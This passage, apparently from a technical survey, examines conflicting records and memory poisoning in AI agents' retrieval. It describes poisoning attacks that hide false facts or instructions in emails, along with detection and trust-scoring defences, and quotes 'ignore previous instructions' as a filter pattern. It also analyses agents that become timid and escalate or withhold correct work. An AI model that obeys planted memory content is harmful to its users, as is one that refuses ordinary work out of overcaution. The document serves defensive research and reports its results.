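Memory records mostly conflict in the same ways as documents, and an assistant likewise needs to retrieve both sides. But a web page usually still contains the conditions attached to a claim, whereas consolidation may have removed them from a memory record. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend storing each fact with its time, source and conditions. Training may also help a model detect a false date for a famous event, but not an error about Halden's bank account. However, an assistant can often ask the person a memory concerns, which a web search engine can't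 easily do.

### Detecting a contradiction

When two records have the same structured key, a program can compare their values directly. Comparing free text usually requires a language model or a trained classifier, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 10 for five records to 190 for 20.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of language model calls by checking most pairs of texts with a small classifier. The classifier receives the two texts' embeddings, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, and estimates whether the texts conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model decides instead.

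| Method | Accuracy | Time | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 89.2% | 0.12 seconds | $0 in model fees |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 90.8% | 0.85 seconds | $12.80 |
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | 2.34 seconds | $34.00 |

The combined method cost 62% less than using the language model for every pair, but it made almost twice as many errors. It found 85.6% of the conflicts, and 92.1% of its warnings were correct. Classifying the type of conflict was harder, with 74.3% accuracy. These tests used conflicts that GPT-4o had inserted into existing material, and performance fell somewhat on naturally ambiguous questions. For a large payment, the savings may not justify the extra errors.

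Another approach is to change the embeddings. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained two encoders to separate what a sentence is about from what it claims about that subject. The semantic encoder places paraphrases and contradictions near the original statement and unrelated statements farther away. The factual encoder keeps only the paraphrases close. Two statements that are close in the semantic space but far apart in the factual space are therefore likely to contradict each other.

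The method scored 84.3 on F1, a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, compared with 71.2 for prompting a language model. It then passes the two similarity scores to the answering model, along with an estimate of whether that model could answer from its own knowledge. The work mainly concerns conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training. Separating subject from claim should also help compare two memory records, but the F1 scores don't measure how well the method would distinguish 4417 from 9902.

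Ye and colleagues also derive how much detection errors raise the rate of wrong answers:

increase = (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε) + ρ[(1 − α)β + αζ − ε]

Here ρ is the share of searches that return misleading text, α is the share of those searches that the detector misses, and γ is its false-alarm rate on other searches. The model's error rate is ε on good text without a warning, β with a warning, and ζ when misleading text goes undetected.

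Suppose 20% of searches return misleading text, and the detector misses 15% of those cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the other searches. The model makes errors 5% of the time on good text, 10% with a warning and 80% after a missed conflict. The overall error rate then rises from 5% to 8.3%, an increase of 3.3 percentage points. Halving the share of missed conflicts would reduce the increase to about 2.3 points, while eliminating every false alarm would reduce it to 3.1. This calculation counts only wrong answers, so it leaves out the time people spend reading false alarms.

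### Identifying the type before answering

Models handle conflicts better with guidance on what kind of answer to give. Cattan and colleagues compared four prompts on CONFLICTS. The plain prompt gave the model the question and search results. A two-step prompt had it identify the conflict type before answering, a one-step prompt asked for the type and the answer together, and the fourth prompt supplied the correct type.

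With the plain prompt, the models' answers suited the conflict type 59% to 68% of the time. On average, the one-step prompt raised this by 5.5 percentage points, the two-step prompt by 9, and giving the models the correct label by 24. The models could evidently write suitable answers but often failed to recognise the type of conflict. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time. All the models tested are much older than today's leading models.

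The answers usually contained the right fact even with the plain prompt, so the problem was often how they presented it. For a question about visitors to the International Space Station, one answer gave 258 and "over 260" as competing figures. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and explained that the lower numbers were older.

The two-step prompt helped most on questions with conflicting opinions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, it raised the share of suitable answers to these questions from 36.2% to 73.3%, but lowered the share from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions with no conflict. Looking for conflicts can therefore make a model hedge when the sources agree.

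*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained four open-weight models to judge whether each document supported an answer, then name the conflict type, and finally answer or refuse. Of the 736 test questions, 128 called for refusal because the documents didn't contain enough evidence. F1 for refusals was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards, even with a prompt of only 40 words.

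The trained models gained little from being told the correct type. Suitable answers rose by about 1.3 points, and decisions to answer or refuse barely changed. The untrained models mostly did worse with this information, unlike the larger models in the CONFLICTS test, so a label may help only models that can use it.

These refusal scores measure whether a model notices insufficient evidence, not whether it recognises a dispute between two well-supported claims. Refusing whenever sources disagree would be a mistake, and Mishra and colleagues consider it no better than answering with false confidence. Their automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on whether an answer suited its conflict type, so small differences in that score mean little.

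### RAMDocs and MADAM-RAG

One search can return several kinds of disagreement at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests this with RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. A question can have up to three valid answers, supported by different numbers of documents. It can also have up to two documents that contain a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality.

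In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the player. A complete answer includes the first two years, explains that they belong to different people, and leaves out the third.

The MADAM-RAG method gives each document to a separate copy of a language model. Each copy answers from its own document, and another model, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The copies then see the combined answer and may defend or revise their own. The process stops when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

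The table compares this with putting every document into one prompt. FaithEval's questions each have a single right answer, and some of the documents are misleading. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
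| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG helped much more when documents had a single kind of conflict than on RAMDocs, which mixes several kinds. It did help retain valid answers that had fewer supporting documents. When one valid answer had one supporting document and the other had up to three, the ordinary prompt became less accurate as the imbalance grew, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy stayed fairly steady. Adding more false documents made both methods less accurate.

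On RAMDocs, adding an aggregator in the first round raised F1 for the answers from 59.8 to 68.6. Without it, the system joined the separate answers, including the false ones.

Like RobustRAG, MADAM-RAG would probably favour 9902 unless the system first grouped the Halden records by origin. Even then, the debate would add no evidence about Halden's bank, and the model copies might just repeat their records. With five documents and three rounds, the method would also need up to 18 model calls, including three by the aggregator. It seems more useful for detecting when two records concern different companies than for deciding whether an email is genuine.

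### Resolve, show, ask or abstain

After detecting a contradiction, a system can choose one side, show both, ask someone or leave the task undone. ConflictRAG chooses according to the type of conflict. It prefers the latest source when information has changed over time and presents every view when sources differ in opinion. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. Criteria that separate the sources more clearly get more weight.

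In tests on 200 factual conflicts, this scoring led to the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. But for Halden, the consistency score could favour the three copies of 9902, and treating the dispute as a change over time would favour the email because it is newer. The authority scores also come from a language model, so trust tiers based on logged channels would be safer.

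A system that chooses between sources also needs to account for how each tends to be wrong. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated 480 people whose profiles, plans, self-reports, activity logs and device data disagreed. For example, someone's plans and self-reports might both overstate how much they exercise. Majority voting was right about 69% of the time, compared with 77.3% for using the best single source for each type of question.

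A program trained on examples with known answers learned how each source distorted the facts and reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the best prompted language model. When the program could skip uncertain questions, it answered 78.3% of all questions, with 85.3% accuracy. These figures imply it would have answered roughly 62% of the skipped questions correctly, so abstaining also withholds many right answers. Prompted models gained less than 2 points from the option to skip, consistent with models' general tendency not to abstain. A system should therefore not rely on the model alone to decide when the evidence is too weak.

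A simple rule is to compare the expected cost of each action. Suppose the Halden invoice is for €12,000, and q is the probability that Halden really has moved to 9902. Paying 9902 loses the full amount if the email is a fraud. If Halden has moved, a payment to 4417 comes back, at a cost of €100 in fees and delay. A phone call costs €20 of staff time and settles the question. The expected costs in euros are:

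pay 4417 = 100q

pay 9902 = 12,000(1 − q)

call = 20

| Chance that 9902 is right | Pay 4417 | Pay 9902 | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €5 | €11,400 | €20 |
| 30% | €30 | €8,400 | €20 |
| 99.9% | €99.90 | €12 | €20 |

On cost alone, the assistant should pay 4417 if q is below 20%, pay 9902 if q is above about 99.8%, and ask for a call if q is in between. But the administrator's rule takes precedence and forbids paying 9902 without the call, however likely the number is to be right. The estimate of q should come from origins, trust tiers and past experience, since a model's stated confidence isn't reliable.

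The same comparison gives a general rule.

| Response | When to use it | Halden example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | The expected cost of choosing one side is lower than the cost of checking | Pay 4417 when the email is very probably fraudulent |
| Show both | The user wants information and can weigh it, or the dispute is about opinion | List both numbers when someone asks what the store contains |
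| Ask | Someone can settle the dispute for less than the expected cost of guessing | Ask finance to phone Halden |
| Abstain | Nobody can settle it in time, and waiting costs less than guessing | Leave the invoice unpaid over the weekend |

### Writing the notice

When the assistant asks for help, the user needs enough information to act. This notice is poor:

> There is conflicting information about Halden's bank details. Three sources give 9902 and two give 4417. Please verify before continuing.

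It counts copies as separate sources and makes 9902 look better supported. It doesn't give any dates, explain what happened to the payment or say who should verify the number. A hurried user might reply to the suspicious email to check it. A better notice would be:

> I haven't paid Halden's €12,000 invoice. The supplier register, updated in May, gives an account ending in 4417. One unverified email from June gives one ending in 9902, and the other two records with that number repeat the email. Company policy requires finance to confirm a changed account by phone. Could you ask them to call Halden on a phone number we had before the email arrived?

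The second notice puts the state of the task first and gives the reader a next step. It includes each number only once, since repetition can make a claim seem truer to both people and models. The software should fill in the source and date from its log, so the model can't leave out the word "unverified".

Conflict notices probably do little to improve the system's answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the notices from ConflictRAG's output, correctness fell by only 1.3 points, while the answers' transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Removing conflict detection reduced correctness by 16.6 points. Notices help because a person can catch the mistake when the system has chosen the wrong side.

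### False balance, tired readers and manufactured disputes

Showing both sides can give a false claim equal standing with a true one. Wang and colleagues argue in their discussion of MADAM-RAG that including misinformation may do more harm than missing a valid answer. This is a good reason to keep discredited claims out of the answer, as the CONFLICTS guidelines for misinformation also recommend. But a system that always hides the weaker side would also hide the first report of a real change. When the dispute is unresolved and could affect what someone does, the notice should include the weaker claim and the evidence for and against it. If the claim is too weak to affect the decision, logging it is enough.

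Readers may also start to ignore notices that appear too often. The figures for ConflictRAG's detector imply that it raises a false alarm on about 5% of pairs that don't conflict. Its test set had many conflicts, but a well-kept memory may have few. If only 1% of pairs conflict and the detector's error rates stay the same, then among 1,000 pairs it would find about 9 of the 10 real conflicts and raise about 53 false alarms. Only about one warning in seven would be right. If each search returns five records, which make 10 pairs, 100 searches would produce those 1,000 pairs.

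The system can send fewer notices by comparing only records about the same attribute and interrupting the user only when the conflict could change an action. It should also save the outcome of each check. If finance confirms that the June email was fraudulent, another copy of that email shouldn't trigger a second call, but a new report from an independent source should.

An attacker can also use conflict detection to block legitimate work. If any disagreement stopped a payment, someone who can't get the company to pay 9902 could still delay Halden's payments by emailing a different account number every week. Under the cost rule, an unverified email holds up a payment to 4417 only if there is at least a 20% chance that it is genuine. The company can also group all such emails into one dispute and settle it with a single call to Halden.

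If most recent emails about changed accounts were fraudulent, the assistant would also give a genuine email from Halden a low probability of being real and keep paying 4417. It should therefore report the email to finance even if it doesn't hold the payment. A daily list of unconfirmed account changes would let finance find the genuine one without letting any sender stop a payment.

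## When caution makes memory useless

Any retrieval constraint will affect some true records as well as false ones. If Halden really has moved to account 9902, a rule that holds back the June email leaves the company paying the wrong account. A memory is timid when its constraints make the agent withhold, hedge or escalate even though its records were correct.

Security tests often miss this problem because they usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. An agent that refuses every task gets the best possible score, zero.

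### Forms and measures of timidity

Timidity can enter at four points between the arrival of a record and the agent's action, and each calls for its own measure.

| Form | Halden example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to store | The assistant saves nothing from email, so it never learns of a genuine change of account | Acceptance of true corrections |
| Withholding at retrieval | A filter drops the register's entry before the model sees it | False quarantine rate |
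| Hedging in the answer | The assistant finds 4417 in the register but replies that it can't be sure | Accuracy without attack, counting an evasive answer as wrong |
| Escalating every decision | The assistant asks finance to approve each routine payment to 4417 | Escalation on correct records |

The false quarantine rate is the number of harmless items a defence blocks divided by the number of harmless items it judges. It can be measured when records are saved as well as when they are retrieved. Accuracy without attack measures the combined effect on ordinary work, which can be large. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

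A single metric is not enough to judge whether an agent is too cautious. An agent that escalates everything may have a false quarantine rate of zero because it reads every record, even though it never acts. Singh's channel cap stopped every simulated attack from low-tier channels, but it cut accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through such a channel.

### Distrust instructions and "unverified" labels

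One simple precaution is to tell the agent not to trust its memory. *Manufactured Confidence* tested this on the access-control agent and on a second agent that approved or refused expenses based on the remaining budget. Each agent's memory record came in three versions. The first stated the value plainly. The second added a passive note that nobody had verified it. The third labeled the record unreliable and included an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it.

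When the access agent's record was false, the instruction reduced wrong grants from 77% to zero on all five models. It also reduced the budget agent's wrong decisions to zero on four models and to 6% on Llama 3.1. Kwon then gave the access agent a correct record, so it had everything it needed to decide, but with the instruction all five models escalated every request.

The passive note was less extreme but unreliable.

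| Model | Wrong grants with a false record and the note | Escalations with a correct record and the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The models that made fewer wrong grants also escalated more correct records. This is expected, because the note was the same whether the record was true or false. It could make a model more cautious, but it couldn't help the model distinguish true records from false ones.

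The note's effect also changed with the setting. In the tests of wording, "recorded but never verified" almost eliminated wrong grants. But when Kwon planted the false claim through mem0 and added an "unverified" tag, the rate of wrong grants across the five models ranged from 28% for Llama to 52% for Sonnet. Kwon suggests that models tend to ignore a tag beside a confident sentence because the sentence still sounds confident, whereas a tentative sentence includes the doubt in the claim.

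The agents escalated everything because the memory record was their only evidence of the user's clearance. In Kwon's test with an authoritative directory, the three models avoided wrong grants, granted the legitimate requests and escalated nothing. They also decided correctly when the memory record had no warning attached, so the improvement came from the directory and not from the warning.

The directory was reliable by design, so the experiment shows that a good second source can restore correct decisions, but not what happens when that source is outdated or poisoned.

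Escalation also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. Staff who have to approve every decision may stop reading the requests, just as readers start to ignore frequent conflict notices.

### Four defences on harmless conversations

Bhowmik measured how much defences degrade an agent's answers when nobody is attacking. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with mem0 as its memory and retrieved ten records for each question. It read the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Each version of the system ran three times, giving 765 answers per version.

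| Defence | What it does | Items blocked | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Blocks turns containing phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 0% | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance checking | Blocks turns that didn't come from the user | 0% | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Asks a model whether each turn looks suspicious before saving it | 0.4% | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
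| Reranker | Asks a model whether to trust each retrieved record | 2.2% | +0.6 points | 3.0% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so a real loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The gain with anomaly detection is probably not a real benefit. Blocking a turn changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, and one conversation's accuracy changed by 9 points under provenance checking even though it blocked nothing.

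We can infer little about the drawbacks of provenance checking from its zero result, because the test contained nothing for it to block. LoCoMo's turns have no record of origin, and the program treated all of them as the user's. In a store that mixes user messages with emails, web pages and tool outputs, the same rule could block a lot.

The reranker withheld at least one record from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the 169 cases where it withheld a record, without knowing how the answers had been affected, and Bhowmik settled the four the annotator was unsure about. Withholding had any justification in the record's content in only 2 of the 50 cases.

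A defence can be wrong this often without a visible loss of accuracy because most of the dropped records didn't determine the answer. Of the 48 unjustified drops, 22 removed a record unrelated to the question. The other 26 removed a relevant one, but the model often had nine others to work from, and a correct answer became wrong in only 3 of those cases. If the sample is typical, the 169 drops made about 10 of the 765 answers wrong, a loss of 1.3%, which is within the study's margin of error.

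This is less reassuring when one record in the store matters a great deal. No other Halden record repeats the finance administrator's rule about changed accounts, so dropping that rule could change what the assistant does with the invoice.

The reranker's prompt helps explain its mistakes. The model saw a warning that some records might be planted, and it saw each record alone, without the question or the conversation the record came from, so it had little basis for judging a short fragment. The system also repeated the judgement at every retrieval, and records dropped at least once were dropped 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests showing the model the question and the original turn, but hasn't tested this.

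### Trust scores in a health-records agent

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1 and stores only those that score high enough. The score combines a model's assessment with checks on the answer and the generated code, and a check for known attack phrases. In the tests, the agent answered questions about patients, and the attacker tried to make it look up one patient's data under another's number.

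With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a second trust filter at retrieval would have removed none of them.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a defence needs a carefully calibrated threshold, but their figures suggest that calibration alone would have achieved little. No candidate in either run scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range would have given the same results. With Gemini, the 54 poisoned records and the 28 harmless ones all had the same score, so no threshold could have separated them. The score had to be based on better evidence, and the researchers also propose checking a claimed change of patient number against a reliable database.

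Their attack experiments give another reason not to empty a memory. When the store held no earlier records, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%. The good records competed with the planted ones for retrieval and gave the model correct examples to follow. A filter that discards good records can therefore make the attack more likely to succeed. The experiment used one pair of patients and small, older models, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

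### Stricter rules for saving records

Torres and colleagues compared three levels of strictness in email assistants. Their attack, GhostWriter, hides false information or instructions in ordinary emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of attacks later changed what an assistant did. The tests covered five memory systems, each running on four models.

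The loosest policy asks a model whether a record will be useful. The middle policy has the model score the record from 0 to 1 on four points: future usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, how far the record resembles an instruction *t*, and how identifiable its origin is *o*. The program then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and stores the record if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, which makes V = 0.8, so the program rejects it. A plain fact has t = 0, which makes V zero whatever its origin. The Halden email would therefore pass if the model considered it useful, because u = 1 gives U = 0.6 even with a reliability of zero.

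The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any record with a low vulnerability score, which indicates that the record could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then looks for signs that the email manipulated the first. A separate screen can examine records at retrieval.

Politely worded attacks were the hardest to detect. The strictest policy reduced the share that was stored to an average of 15% on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it still let through 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the first three models, and about 20% did on Llama.

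Torres and colleagues measured usefulness with questions and tasks based on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. For the memory system A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the answers' F1 similarity to the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04. Most other systems followed the same pattern, although ExpeL, which stores past action plans, lost more as the policies became stricter. Llama rejected many legitimate records even under the loosest policy, so how many legitimate records are rejected depends on the model applying the policy as well as the policy's strictness.

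These results are more encouraging than those from the health-records agent, but they leave the Halden problem open. A new account number changes where the assistant sends money, so the strictest policy might reject the email whether it was fraudulent or genuine. The simulated week included changed facts, such as a rescheduled client demonstration, but the scores average them with everything else, so they don't show how many true corrections from outsiders the policy would reject. The researchers also didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

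### Coverage and trust in curated retrieval

Another cautious design retrieves only from pre-approved sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with open web search for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The approved collection held about 670 expert-written articles from 2011 to 2013. The system answered 287 questions in each mode, and five reviewers with a background in European affairs assessed 449 of the answers.

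| | Approved collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The comparison in the second row is uneven. Reviewers could flag approved articles only for being out of date, but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Nobody had updated the approved collection since 2013, so it was also bound to lack material on a 2026 referendum. A better-maintained collection would presumably have supported more answers.

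Among answers that addressed the question, those from approved articles passed an average of 5.3 of the other six quality criteria, compared with 4.9 for web answers. The approved collection's disadvantage was almost entirely that it covered fewer questions. When it had no relevant material, the system usually reported this instead of inventing an answer, which is the right behaviour.

It may also have hedged too much. Of the answers from the collection, 70% included a disclaimer about insufficient information. The published figures imply that roughly half of the answers that addressed the question included one, though some of those disclaimers may have been justified.

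An agent that retrieves only high-tier records faces the same trade-off. It will give fewer badly sourced answers, but it will have no information about anything its approved sources don't cover yet, such as a supplier's recent change of bank.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even an accurate filter withholds mostly good records when bad ones are rare. Suppose 1 record in 1,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of poisoned records and drops 2% of good ones. The 2% is close to the rate Bhowmik measured for the reranker. For every 1,000 records, the filter catches 0.9 poisoned ones on average and drops about 20 good ones, or about 22 good records for each poisoned one it catches.

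That can still be worthwhile. Let L be the average loss when a poisoned record gets through and c the average cost of withholding a good one. Both averages include the many records that would have changed nothing. If p is the share of records that are poisoned, d the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of good records it drops, the filter pays for itself when

p · d · L > (1 − p) · f · c

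With the figures above, L has to be more than about 22 times c.

| Use of the memory | Loss from a poisoned record | Cost of withholding a good one | Loss avoided per 1,000 records | Cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | €12,000 | €20 for a phone call | €10,800 | €400 |
| Finding meeting rooms | €15 | €2 | €13.50 | €40 |

The filter is clearly worth having for payments, and would remain worthwhile unless fewer than about 1 record in 27,000 were poisoned. For meeting rooms, it costs about three times what it saves.

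Reducing false drops improves the ratio of good records withheld to bad ones caught much more than catching more attacks does. If the filter dropped 1% of good records instead of 2%, the ratio would fall from 22 to 11. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would only reduce it from 22 to 20.

The catch rate also has to be measured on the kind of attack the store will face. The content screen in *Utility Under Attack* detected 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 plainly worded false statements. Against those statements, d is zero, so the filter isn't worth even a small loss of usefulness.

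### Matching strictness to the action

A single level of strictness would be too high for meeting rooms or too low for payments. The system can avoid this by keeping doubtful records and deciding how to treat each one when the agent is about to use it.

In the example above, a record that the filter flags has about a 4.3% chance of being poisoned. Relying on it for a €12,000 payment carries an expected loss of about €517, so the assistant should check it with a €20 phone call. Relying on it for a meeting room carries an expected loss of about €0.65, less than the €2 cost of doing without it, so the assistant should use it.

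The June email from Halden could then serve some tasks and not others.

| Task | What the assistant does with the email |
|---|---|
| A buyer asks what Halden has written recently | Shows the email with its source and date |
| Finance wants a list of suppliers that may have changed banks | Includes Halden, marked as unconfirmed |
| The assistant is about to pay an invoice | Does not take the account number from the email |

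The developer should set these levels in advance for each type of action. If the model judged the stakes itself, a persuasive record could lead it to treat a payment as routine.

### Demotion before exclusion

When a record is doubtful but might be true, the system can give it less prominence instead of removing it. This is hard to do well, because a large enough penalty has the same effect as removal.

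*Utility Under Attack* gives the clearest example. Its system ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. At the default weights, trust could outweigh a similarity difference of at most 0.175. The planted statements gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the wording of likely questions, so the defence made no detectable difference. The attack reduced accuracy on the LongMemEval questions from 85% to 30%, although the planted statements made up 1.2% of the store.

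Raising the weight on trust lowered an untrusted record's score by 0.245, while similarity could add at most 0.45, so an untrusted record could rank above a trusted one only if its similarity was more than 0.54 higher. Accuracy rose from 32% to 70% when most untrusted records were harmless and the answers were elsewhere. When the answers were in untrusted records, none of those records reached the model for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

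The paper concludes that no weight would have worked well for this formula and these records, because a penalty large enough to beat an attacker who imitates the question would also exclude honest records that come from the same channels. The paper suggests limiting how many places untrusted records can occupy instead, but does not build or test such a system.

With three places, for example, the system could reserve one for the most relevant low-tier record and two for higher tiers. The Halden email would reach the model, labelled as unverified, but its summary and the web page could not take the other places. An attacker could still fill the low-tier place and keep out an honest email, so the limit reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

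Asking the model to prefer good sources is a weaker form of demotion. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted websites in the prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%.

### A second check

An agent can check a doubtful record again before acting on it, rather than trusting it blindly or giving up. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* recommends treating a retrieved record as a hypothesis until the agent has compared it with the current state of the world. For example, a coding agent can open the file that a note describes, and a purchasing assistant can check the supplier register.

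The assistant should check the register before deciding whether to escalate. If it is about to pay 4417 and the register matches, it can pay without involving anyone. If the register doesn't match, or only an email supports the number, finance needs to call. People then spend their time on the few payments that a lookup can't settle.

The second source must also be able to reveal the mistake, which a register can't do if the assistant updated it from the email.

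### Earning promotion

Low-tier records also need a way to become trusted, or the agent will never learn anything that first arrives through an untrusted channel. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a system that promotes a candidate record to long-term memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review. GovMem groups observations that share a prompt, tool or earlier event, so that copies don't count as separate support. It also looks for evidence against the claim.

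The researchers compared it with simpler methods on 120 candidate records that people had labelled as safe or unsafe to store.

| Method | Promoted records that were unsafe | Safe records promoted automatically | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of named sources and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review all candidates without independent support | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

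GovMem was safe mainly because it left most of the work to people. It didn't reject any safe records outright, but it left more than half of them waiting for review, and a company without enough reviewers would in effect have lost those. The simple rule in the last row was almost exactly as safe, promoted about twice as many safe records and needed fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't yet improve on it.

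Some collections may contain very little worth promoting. Two reviewers examined 133 candidates from the work of outside coding agents and judged none safe to promote automatically, including 11 that had passed GovMem's verification step. Many were standard program messages or notes that applied only to one task. The reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the labels, so human review isn't a perfect standard either.

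Promoting the claim in the Halden email could take only a few steps. The assistant stores 9902 as a pending claim and adds it to finance's list. If finance confirms the number by phone, the system creates a new record with finance as its source, and that record can replace 4417. The email stays in its low tier, as does any later email from the same address, because finance confirmed only the number.

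A successful payment to 9902 shouldn't count towards promotion, because a payment to a fraudster's account would succeed too. Each pending claim also needs a deadline, such as the date of the next Halden invoice, so that a genuine change doesn't wait indefinitely. If finance records when each claim arrived and how it was settled, the company can measure how many true corrections the memory accepts and how long they take.

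## Combining the constraints in one retrieval policy

An agent has to apply all these constraints to the same records, and they can conflict. In the Halden store, the June email is more recent, the supplier register is more trusted, and the finance administrator's rule governs the payment whichever number is right. The simplest way to combine the constraints is to score each record on every one and add the scores, but recency can then offset low trust.

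### Why a sum lets freshness buy off low trust

Suppose a developer ranks records by this score:

score = 0.5 · similarity + 0.3 · trust + 0.2 · recency

| Record | Similarity | Trust | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (register, 4417) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| D (email, 9902) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The register scores 0.18 more than the email on trust, but the email scores 0.16 more on recency and 0.05 more on similarity, so the email ranks first. If the email were as old as the register's entry, it would score 0.58 and rank below the register. A fraudster could return an old email to first place by sending it again.

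Multiplying the three values has the same problem, since the email scores 0.27 and the register 0.14. Multiplication excludes a record only if one of its values is zero. Raising the weight on trust doesn't solve the problem either. *Utility Under Attack* found that a weight large enough to stop planted statements also excluded honest records from the same channels.

Some constraints are limits and others are preferences, but adding their scores together treats them all as preferences. In *MAP-Graph*, permission is a limit and trust is a preference. If trust were also a limit, the system would discard evidence just for being less reliable.

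### Forcepoint's memory risk score

The security vendor Forcepoint has proposed an additive risk score for deciding what an agent may store. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a gateway that saves each memory with its source, date, confirmation status, trust score and risk score. The gateway rates the source's reputation and adds 30 points of risk for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or vendor, 40 for contradicting an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking. If a memory's risk score is high, the gateway may reject it, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted, or ask the user to confirm it.

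The Halden email would get at least 60 points, 40 for contradicting 4417 and 20 for concerning a bank account, whether it was genuine or fraudulent. The gateway's more useful safeguard is to hold any contradictory memory until the user confirms it, regardless of its score.

The article's demonstration code uses a simpler scorer without the contradiction check. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns a memory matches and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed it, then flags memories that score 50 or more. The sentence "Halden's account ends in 9902" matches none of the patterns, so even unconfirmed it would score 25 and pass. Faizan presents the code as a proof of concept, reports no evaluation of the proposal, and leaves checking memories again at retrieval for future work. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* objects that scoring makes poisoning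 harder but doesn't change how an agent treats the memories that get through.

### Three architectures

The best argument for a weighted sum is that labels are often wrong. A gate can exclude a record because of one wrong label, while a sum lets other signals compensate. Developers can also fit the weights to past results. Some trade-offs between signals are reasonable too. For example, an older note about a meeting room may well deserve to rank above a newer one that is barely relevant to the question. A sum therefore suits low-stakes searches and the final ranking of records that have already passed stricter tests.

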